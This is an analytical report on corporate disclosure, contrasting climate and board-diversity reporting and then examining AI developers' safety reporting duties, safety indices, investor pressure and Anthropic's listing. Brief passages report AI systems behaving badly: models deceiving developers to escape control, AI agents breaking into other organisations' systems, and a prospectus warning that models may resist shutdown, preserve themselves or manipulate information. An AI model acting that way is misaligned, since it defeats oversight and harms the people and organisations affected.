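The contrast between climate and board diversity looks like a natural experiment. Investors kept asking for climate information, and most large companies kept publishing it. The biggest asset managers and the biggest proxy adviser withdrew their demands on board diversity. If companies then stopped publishing the board diversity matrix but kept reporting emissions, that would seem to show how much investor demand matters.

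The weakest part of this argument is that it assumes a change in diversity disclosure, whereas the change in climate disclosure has been measured. No one appears to have published a matching count of Nasdaq companies. Companies put the matrix in their proxy statements or on their websites, so a researcher could collect the figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026 fairly easily.

Even with that count, political pressure on the companies themselves would make it hard to tell why they stopped disclosing. On 21 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to look for large companies to investigate over diversity programmes and required federal contractors to certify that they ran no illegal ones. ISS changed its policy three weeks later, so the penalty for silence fell at almost the same time as the legal risk of publishing rose. A company that dropped its matrix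 in the spring of 2025 might have done so because ISS had changed its policy, because its lawyers feared an investigation, or because Nasdaq no longer required it. Investors probably retreated in response to the same politics, so it would be wrong to treat their retreat as a separate event.

Climate reporting has drawn political attacks too, but publishing an emissions figure has not exposed companies to nearly the same threat. Laws elsewhere also support it. California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions, with the first reports due on 10 November 2026. In this first round, a company can submit an explanatory statement instead if, in December 2024, it was neither collecting emissions data nor planning to. Companies that were already collecting data then can't avoid reporting by stopping, so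 large companies have a strong reason to continue whatever their shareholders want.

Many large US companies are subject to several sets of climate rules at once (Tonello, 2025, *Corporate Climate Disclosures and Practices*). Some have European subsidiaries, and some operate in countries that have adopted the International Sustainability Standards Board's standards. Very few foreign laws, however, require US companies to disclose the race of their directors. Some customers also need climate information from their suppliers for their own accounts, but few ask who sits on a supplier's board.

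Investor demand on climate and on board diversity also differs less than it first appears. Pension funds, European managers and coalitions kept asking for climate information, but the three largest American managers treated the two subjects more alike, sharply cutting their support for climate proposals over the same years. If their votes mattered most, climate disclosure should have fallen further than it has. Either pressure from the remaining investors has been enough to sustain it, or investors were not the main reason companies reported.

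Comparisons within each subject are better. Companies on the New York Stock Exchange never had to publish Nasdaq's board diversity matrix, but they faced the same investors and the same president. If they dropped board diversity data as quickly as Nasdaq companies did, the loss of the rule explains little. ISS's policy on racial and ethnic diversity applied only to companies in certain broad share indices. Nasdaq companies just outside those indices therefore lost the rule without losing any ISS pressure on that point, and they can usefully be compared with similar companies just inside. Differences in size would still complicate the result, though less than the differences between an emissions report and a table about directors.

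The effect of investor pressure on climate disclosure is easiest to see in companies below California's revenue threshold with no business in Europe. The fall in reports among small and mid-sized companies suggests that investor demand alone does not keep many of them reporting, but a proper test would have to compare companies that institutions pressed with those they did not. In Europe, a new rule may help distinguish investor pressure from customer pressure. From fiscal 2027, a company preparing a CSRD report may not demand more information from suppliers with 1,000 employees or fewer than the EU's voluntary standard contains (Mondaq, *CSRD Simplification Takes Shape*, 2026). If a small listed company continues to publish more than that, its investors are a more likely reason than its customers' reporting needs.

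## What AI developers must report on safety and what they report by choice

In January 2025, President Trump ended a federal reporting requirement for AI developers that was less than 15 months old. This is the closest the AI field has come to having a mandatory disclosure rule lapse, but it provides little evidence about voluntary disclosure because the public never saw the reports.

### The 2023 order and its revocation

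The White House order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use" foundation models, general-purpose models capable enough to threaten national security. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

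The order relied on the Defense Production Act. Its reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that the duty might not affect most AI systems. A second order revoked the first on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

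Companies sent these reports to the government and had no duty to publish them. Investors therefore lost no public information when the reporting duty ended, and outsiders can't compare coverage before and after. The revocation may still have had an indirect effect, since a company that no longer has to show the government its test results has one less reason to run the tests.

The federal government has since relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. In May 2026, Trump was preparing an order that had more compulsory elements and allowed up to 90 days for a national security review of new models, but he dropped it after technology executives lobbied against it, CPO Magazine reports. The order he issued in June instead set up a voluntary process for developers to work with the government on security, according to Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*.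 The government can still intervene through export controls, though these don't give the public a safety report. The Commerce Department used them in June to suspend Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### What developers published in 2025

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By the end of August 2025, the leading American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had all published one, though no American law yet required it. California's legislature was considering such a law at the time, and the companies may have hoped to influence it.

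Companies published system cards less reliably. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its system card, which Google calls a model card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable available). xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its system card in August.

A year-end count would list Google and xAI as having reported, but people had been using both models for weeks before they could read about the safety tests. Competition to release models quickly is a likely cause of these delays. Revoking the order can't explain them, because the order had never required publication. Another weakness of voluntary reporting, as OpenAI's explanation suggests, is that the developer decides which models need a card.

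### Legal duties at the end of 2026

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law on what AI developers must report about safety. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four reporting duties. Developers must publish a report before releasing a new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the report on a new model covers the model's capabilities and intended uses and, for large developers, the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

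New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk explains that it uses the same thresholds as California's law and requires much the same documents. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but most of the paperwork goes to the Commission's AI Office. Many developers signed a code of practice under which they publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce risks.

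In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

| | Who is covered | What is published | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report with each new model | State attorney general, no required audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
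| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same two documents | State office and attorney general, no required audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, plus $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large AI developers | Similar to California | Independent auditors | – |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with safety duties for the most capable | Summary of training data, sometimes summaries of safety documents | AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
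| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | No public report known | External auditor and board committee | None |

### What stays confidential

Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish risk assessments of this internal use. Legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries sent to the state, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also exempted the summaries and incident reports from public records requests, so a journalist or pension fund can't obtain them that way.

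From 2027, California will publish anonymised totals of safety incidents each year, according to McGuireWoods (2025). New York's new AI office will publish an annual summary of the incidents it learns of, but the quarterly risk assessments it receives go only to government authorities (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help smaller states, but investors would still not see the reports.

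Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. Under the RAISE Act, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must come through weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes the model commits largely on its own, or the model's escape from human control. Developers generally must report an incident only if it results in injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk.

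OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without injuring anyone. OpenAI would probably not have had to report such a break-in under either state's definition unless the agents had deceived it in this way. OpenAI published a technical report in August anyway, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so the report is weak evidence that a developer would voluntarily disclose an incident nobody else knew about.

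### How states check the reports

The first version of the RAISE Act required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). A centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced models and help New York review developers' frameworks, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

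The state laws also make a developer's own promises enforceable. In California, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish or follow its own framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Unlike in a securities fraud case, the regulator doesn't have to prove that the promise was material to investors. But the developer chooses its own risk thresholds and can be hard to hold to a framework that is vague.

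Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, although whistleblowers can sue if a developer violates their rights. In November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company under California's unfair competition law and asked a court to stop the companies from developing new models (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue that the companies' conduct also conflicts with SB 53, according to 24 Chasa's *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*. The case could test whether private groups can use SB 53 indirectly.

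### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

By early December 2026, no federal law had overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but the department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says the commission has no power to displace state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

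States have changed course under pressure even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing. In Utah, a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). A company deciding whether to keep its reporting staff therefore has to consider the pressure on states as well as whether a law is likely to survive in court.

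Congress could still override the state duties. A June 2026 House draft bill would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thinks its ban on state laws would make it harmful overall.

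A narrower federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. It would require developers to publish model cards, adopt risk frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is now rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

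House Republicans hoped in late November to pass a summer AI bill before Democrats take over the chamber on 3 January 2027 (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). After that, a law that only removes the state duties looks much less likely, though Trump could veto a stricter one. Industry still wants uniform rules. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state requirements are especially expensive for smaller businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). That concern is weaker for safety reporting, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

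If a statute or court ruling displaced all three state laws and nothing replaced them, developers in the United States would no longer have to publish a safety framework, explain changes to it, or publish a report with each new model. They could also stop sending states incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks, and the audits Illinois requires would become voluntary. Investors could try to preserve the public documents by asking for them, as they do with climate reports. They would find it harder to get the confidential reports, because a developer willing to tell a regulator about a security failure may not want to tell its shareholders.

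### Scores for present reporting

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

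| | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The institute urges Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework. The other five of the nine companies have one, but all five are American and now subject to state law, so their current reporting doesn't show what they would do without that law. Mistral, which ranked last, is based in the EU, where the law requires little public safety reporting. The institute says even the leading frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

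The grades partly reflect judgements about policy. The information-sharing grade covers whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), but also whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence and answered the institute's survey. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. An investor would learn more from the evidence on each company than from small differences in the overall grade.

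The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies a point for each of 100 disclosure indicators they satisfy, covering how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 points, compared with 58 for a different group in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

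Part of that fall may come from changes in companies and indicators between editions. The index also gives equal weight to facts of very different importance to safety, and companies earn points for disclosing a practice whether it is good or bad. IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything the index covers, but IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models, so it has less to lose by being open.

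### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, promising to pause development if a model became more dangerous than the company's safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports.

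Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would fall behind in safety research. It also said that a single company might be unable to meet the old policy's strictest security requirements without government help, and that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

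The argument is reasonable, because one developer's pause does little if its rivals build the same model months later. But it also suits a company that wants to keep selling new models, and competition was already intense when Anthropic made the promise. The 2023 policy was useful to outsiders mainly because it committed Anthropic to stop when stopping would be expensive.

Under the revision, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. This is an improvement if measured by the number of documents, even though the company gave up its most demanding commitment. American companies did something similar when they removed climate targets from SEC filings but kept reporting their emissions.

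The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but it did not prevent the change. The law penalises developers for breaking their current frameworks, but lets them replace a framework if they publish the new version with a justification. A developer can therefore legally withdraw a promise it no longer wants to keep, as long as it does so publicly before breaking it.

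## What investors have asked of AI developers and what they got

Outside shareholders can't win a vote at most of the leading American AI developers, even if they all agree. Insiders control Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, and OpenAI isn't publicly traded.

| Developer | Listed | Who controls the votes | Can outside shareholders win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Nobody, one vote per share | Yes |
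| Amazon | Yes | Nobody, one vote per share | Yes |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a little over half | No |
| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Since June 2026 | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | No |
| Anthropic | Since November 2026 | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% on most matters, and a trust that elects most directors | No |
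| OpenAI | No, plans to list in 2027 | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | No public vote |

SpaceX is in the table because it merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Races Toward a Wall Street Debut With a Confidential SEC Filing*.

Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has one in Anthropic, so investors could try to influence the two developers through these backers. However, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains on his blog, thezvi. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic and compete with it, a conflict that Anthropic lists among its risks (*Anthropic-Aktie kommt*).

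At a controlled company, the reported result understates outside shareholders' support for a proposal that insiders oppose. If insiders hold 60% of the votes, outsiders hold 40%, and 45% of the outside vote is in favour, the reported support is 0.40 × 45% = 18%. Dividing the reported figure by the outsiders' share of the votes gives the level of outside support, provided every share votes. If a quarter of the outside shares don't vote, a reported 18% means that 54% of the outside votes cast were in favour.

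The SEC's vote thresholds for resubmitting shareholder proposals don't adjust for insider control. If insiders hold 60% of the votes and oppose a proposal, it needs 62.5% of the outside vote to reach the 25% required on a third vote. A company could therefore exclude a proposal that most outside shareholders had supported every time.

### Shareholder proposals on AI

The number of shareholder proposals on AI depends on the definition. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, Wenger's analysis for the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, counts nine in 2024 and nine in 2025 that dealt explicitly with companies' use of AI. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), by Majority Action, a group that campaigns for investors to use their votes on such issues, counts 18 AI-related proposals that went to a vote in 2025.

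Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, an ISS review, also counts proposals on other subjects at companies whose main business depends on AI. By this definition, the number of AI proposals on the ballot did not fall in 2025, although the number of environmental and social proposals overall dropped sharply. Average support for AI proposals declined, but less than for environmental and social proposals overall. The exception was the small group of AI proposals on environmental subjects.

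Mishra lists 13 subjects, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Subjects of proposals, 2022 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Data centres and climate | Emissions and climate plans, fossil fuels, physical climate risks, water |
| Work and bias | Treatment of staff (including discrimination, monitoring and automation), support for workers whom AI displaces |
| Content and personal data | Child safety, data collection and use, misinformation, targeted advertising |
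| Customers' uses | Surveillance, censorship and use in conflict areas, weapons development |
| Governance | Board oversight |

The 13 topics don't include a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, its safety framework or the risk of losing control of a model. A request for board oversight could cover all three, but a company can satisfy it by naming a committee. The list isn't exhaustive, so a few proposals may have addressed these subjects directly. Still, most votes on AI are weak evidence of whether investors would support a request for safety reports like those in system cards.

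Some of the highest early votes came at companies with no controlling shareholder. In 2024, proposals asking for a report on the use of AI and the company's ethical guidelines received about 37.5% of votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix. That December, about 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal on how the company obtains data to train its models.

Majority Action measures independent support, which excludes insiders' votes. Eight of its 18 proposals in 2025 received more than 20% independent support, and five of those received more than 30%. The other ten received 20% or less even with insiders' votes excluded, so those votes explain only part of the low support for AI proposals.

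These counts end with the 2025 season. By then the SEC was already making it easier for companies to exclude proposals, which state comptrollers and treasurers said would limit investors' voice (Comptroller of Maryland, *Comptroller Lierman Joins Fiscal Officers Warning Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2025).

### What companies disclosed afterwards

It is hard to find a disclosure by an AI developer that clearly resulted from a shareholder vote. Microsoft published its first yearly report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after about 21% of votes supported a proposal on AI misinformation. But the company had promised the White House such a report in July 2023, so it would probably have published it anyway.

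Large companies in general disclose something about AI, though often not much. Wenger found that 54% of the S&P 100 described how the board oversees AI in their 2025 proxy statements, 45% had an AI policy or a clear description of one, and only 28% had disclosed both. In a Glass Lewis survey, 65% of US investors wanted every company to disclose its board's oversight of AI, a basic request that many of these companies had not met.

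Wenger notes that the defence contractor Lockheed Martin disclosed a great deal and received no shareholder proposals about AI, perhaps because its disclosures had already satisfied investors. It may also have received none because proponents have mostly targeted technology companies.

Meta is a better example of how long a controlled company can resist investors. It names the board committee responsible for AI but says little about directors' expertise or training. Several AI proposals on its 2025 ballot received high support from shareholders unconnected to the company, but Zuckerberg's votes hid that support in the totals. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of opposing shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). Those shareholders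 had identified a serious financial risk, but their votes did not get Meta to address it in time.

### The coalition on ethical AI

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on social and environmental questions, has run an investor coalition on ethical AI since 2022. The coalition is led by the asset managers Amundi, Fidelity International, Boston Common and Candriam. By February 2024, its members managed more than $8.5 trillion, according to Mishra.

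The coalition first asked the largest technology companies to publish principles for the ethical use of AI. In its own reviews, the alliance found such principles at roughly one in eight large technology companies in 2021 and about a quarter in 2023. The first review covered 150 companies and the second 200, so the added companies may account for part of the increase. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which helped the coalition because companies without a public position on AI also faced pressure from customers, journalists and legislators.

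Since 2024, the coalition has asked for more. It wants companies to publish their principles, show strong oversight of AI, explain which tools and programmes put the principles into practice, and assess AI's impact, especially on human rights.

The third request, for evidence that the principles affect products, is the most useful. But a developer could answer all four requests without disclosing whether its newest model can help someone make a biological weapon, or how often the model deceives the people testing it. The mining investors asked 20 questions directly about the condition of each dam, while the ethical AI coalition has asked mostly about a company's policies and procedures.

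### Pension funds' policies and questions

Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentions AI in its voting policy. Two smaller funds, the San Francisco Employees' Retirement System and the Vermont Pension Investment Commission, were the first US public funds to do so. Both want companies to explain how the board oversees AI and keeps its directors informed.

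San Francisco's fund will generally not base its votes on a company's oversight or disclosure of AI unless there has been a material incident. It may vote against directors if poor oversight has caused "material harm to shareholders". A developer that published nothing about its safety tests would therefore generally keep the fund's vote unless an incident had harmed shareholders.

Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, also considers harm to outsiders. It may vote against the responsible director if it finds evidence of "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance, and will consider supporting shareholder proposals on AI. Norges Bank and the British manager Legal & General have published detailed expectations for companies that make or use AI. They want boards to answer for AI risks, and companies to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems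 and to use independent assessments and audits. These expectations come closest to a request for safety reporting. Majority Action attributes European investors' lead partly to the AI Act and to broader views of fiduciary duty, so these investors too may be passing on a legal requirement.

Funds that meet companies about AI often choose ones that use it. In 2025, the California teachers' pension fund talked to 18 public companies in industries such as retail, restaurants and healthcare about AI's effects on their workers. The asset manager Federated Hermes concentrates on small and medium-sized software companies because it gets better access to their executives and thinks these companies will determine how most people encounter AI. Both choices are sensible, but neither puts much pressure on the companies that train the most capable models.

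Angelo Calvello, a trustee of a police pension fund in Illinois, argues in Institutional Investor that asset owners have been checking the wrong risk. Their questions about "responsible AI" deal with bias, privacy and jobs. He wants a separate set of questions about whether a system behaves as its developer intends, especially under stress or as it becomes more capable. An owner should ask its private equity managers:

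- what controls a company has, and who outside it can verify them
- how the fund would learn that a control had failed, and how quickly
- who is accountable if the system harms a third party, and what the fund could lose
- who has the authority to halt deployment, and whether anyone has ever used it
- whether the company follows any published framework for preparing for dangerous capabilities.

These questions are much better than a request for principles because several have factual answers. A company asked whether anyone has ever halted a deployment, for example, can't easily hide a "no" behind general language. Calvello's article is an opinion piece, though, and it cites no survey to support his claim that almost no private equity manager currently has to answer such questions. His claim that markets haven't priced the risk is also hard to test, since a low probability of catastrophe might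 have little effect on a share price even if investors had considered it carefully.

He is right that pension funds see little of what happens inside developers they own through private equity.

One of Calvello's examples is some evidence that a developer will disclose bad news. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Two of the three had not known until Anthropic told them. This is better evidence than OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, which came after the victim had gone public. No investor is known to have asked for Anthropic's announcement, and it came two months after the company had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the SEC, when its lawyers had good reason to worry about concealing a serious incident from future shareholders.

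*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gathers the widest range of investors' views. It draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and on 60 interviews. The investors came from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia, and discussed what aims and specific actions they could pursue and what would help them.

People who attend a roundtable on AI governance are probably more willing to act than most of their colleagues. The study also mainly covers listed shares, because most participants worked in stewardship teams that handle them. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, three of the seven developers in the table above, were still private when the study came out in April 2026, so the methods these teams knew best didn't apply to them.

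### Letters to SpaceX before its listing

On 14 May 2026, when SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, the comptrollers of New York City and New York State and the head of the California public employees' pension fund (CalPERS) wrote to the company. Together they oversaw more than $1 trillion. SpaceX wanted institutions like these to buy its shares, so it might have been expected to listen to them.

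New York City Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost asked SpaceX for one vote per share, or a date on which Musk's extra votes would end. They also asked for a mostly independent board, different people as chair and chief executive, an end to compulsory arbitration of shareholders' claims, and an independent committee to review deals with Musk's other companies (New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026)). In June, 13 state financial officers joined a second letter on similar points, led by the Council of Institutional Investors (Comptroller of Maryland's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026)).

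SpaceX listed that month anyway, raised about $86 billion and left power concentrated with Musk. None of the four reforms in the May letter concerned AI safety, although SpaceX had owned xAI since February. The funds focused on governance and did not ask SpaceX to publish more about its models.

### The New York City comptroller's letter to Anthropic

Investors raised safety directly with Anthropic as it prepared to list. On 15 October 2026, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urging it to pause the offering until it had dealt with the concerns it had described about safety, governance and the pace of development. Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* reports that Levine cited Amodei's call in September to slow the development of AI, and press accounts of a draft prospectus that mentioned catastrophic or existential risks. Levine argued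 that if those concerns justified prudence about the pace of AI, they also justified it about the timing of an offering.

Levine oversaw pension funds with $330 billion in assets and more than 750,000 members, according to Daily Sabah. Only about $7 million of this, or $1 in every $47,000, was exposed to Anthropic. The city held this stake through private equity funds (CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*), so it had no direct say in how Anthropic behaved.

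The city would soon own more of Anthropic because part of its money tracks the Russell 3000. Once Anthropic joined that index, a spokesperson for Levine said, the funds would "automatically become long-term investors". This gave the comptroller a good reason to write before the listing, but it also weakened his negotiating position, because Anthropic knew that the city's index funds would have to buy its shares.

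Levine mainly asked for a delay. A pause would have given Anthropic time to answer, but compliance with a request to "address these concerns" is hard to verify, and a company could claim it by describing work already under way. Before the listing, six state financial officers reportedly asked Anthropic for a safety plan, voting reform and scenarios for delay. Asking for a plan was closer to asking for disclosure, though California law already required Anthropic to publish a safety framework.

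### The prospectus of 26 October

Anthropic's prospectus was 318 pages long, with nearly 100 pages on risks. The company wrote that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers did not act responsibly, and that its efforts to reduce such risks might fail (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*). It also warned that under some conditions its models might try to preserve themselves, resist shutdown, or conceal and manipulate information (24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*).

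Few companies have told prospective shareholders anything like this, but the law required Anthropic to publish a prospectus. A company may not sell shares to the public without registering them and describing the main risks. It can also be liable for omitting a required material fact, so its lawyers want to include every risk they can think of. The risk factors are good evidence of what a disclosure rule can produce, but we can infer very little from them about what a developer would tell investors by choice.

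Readers also disagreed about how frank the document was. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik thought Anthropic had gone to remarkable lengths to warn investors. Mowshowitz thought the document played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to accept costs for safety, and mentioned existential risk only briefly. He also noted that Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

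Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
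| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The co-founders decide by majority how to cast their single Class F share, so any four of them can decide the vote (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). They can also defeat shareholder proposals. A request for a safety report would fail with 49.9% of the vote even if every Class A holder supported it. The arrangement lasts until about three years after fewer than three of the founders remain at the company. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders still could not replace all the directors at once.

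The trust is the main check on Anthropic's founders. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and he thinks its trustees are better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee has two members: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

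### What changed before the offering

Anthropic amended its prospectus twice in November, and the reported changes were financial. On 2 November it added third-quarter results, which brought revenue for the first nine months of 2026 to $33.2 billion. It also reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing power (ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026)). Press accounts of the first version had put its infrastructure commitments at $518 billion or more.

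National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* attributes the timing of the quarterly figures to SEC rules, under which the company's June accounts would generally have become too old to use from 13 November. It needed newer ones to sell shares after that date. The table of contractual obligations had been blank in the confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the first public version. SEC staff often ask companies to fill such gaps, but it isn't known whether they did so here.

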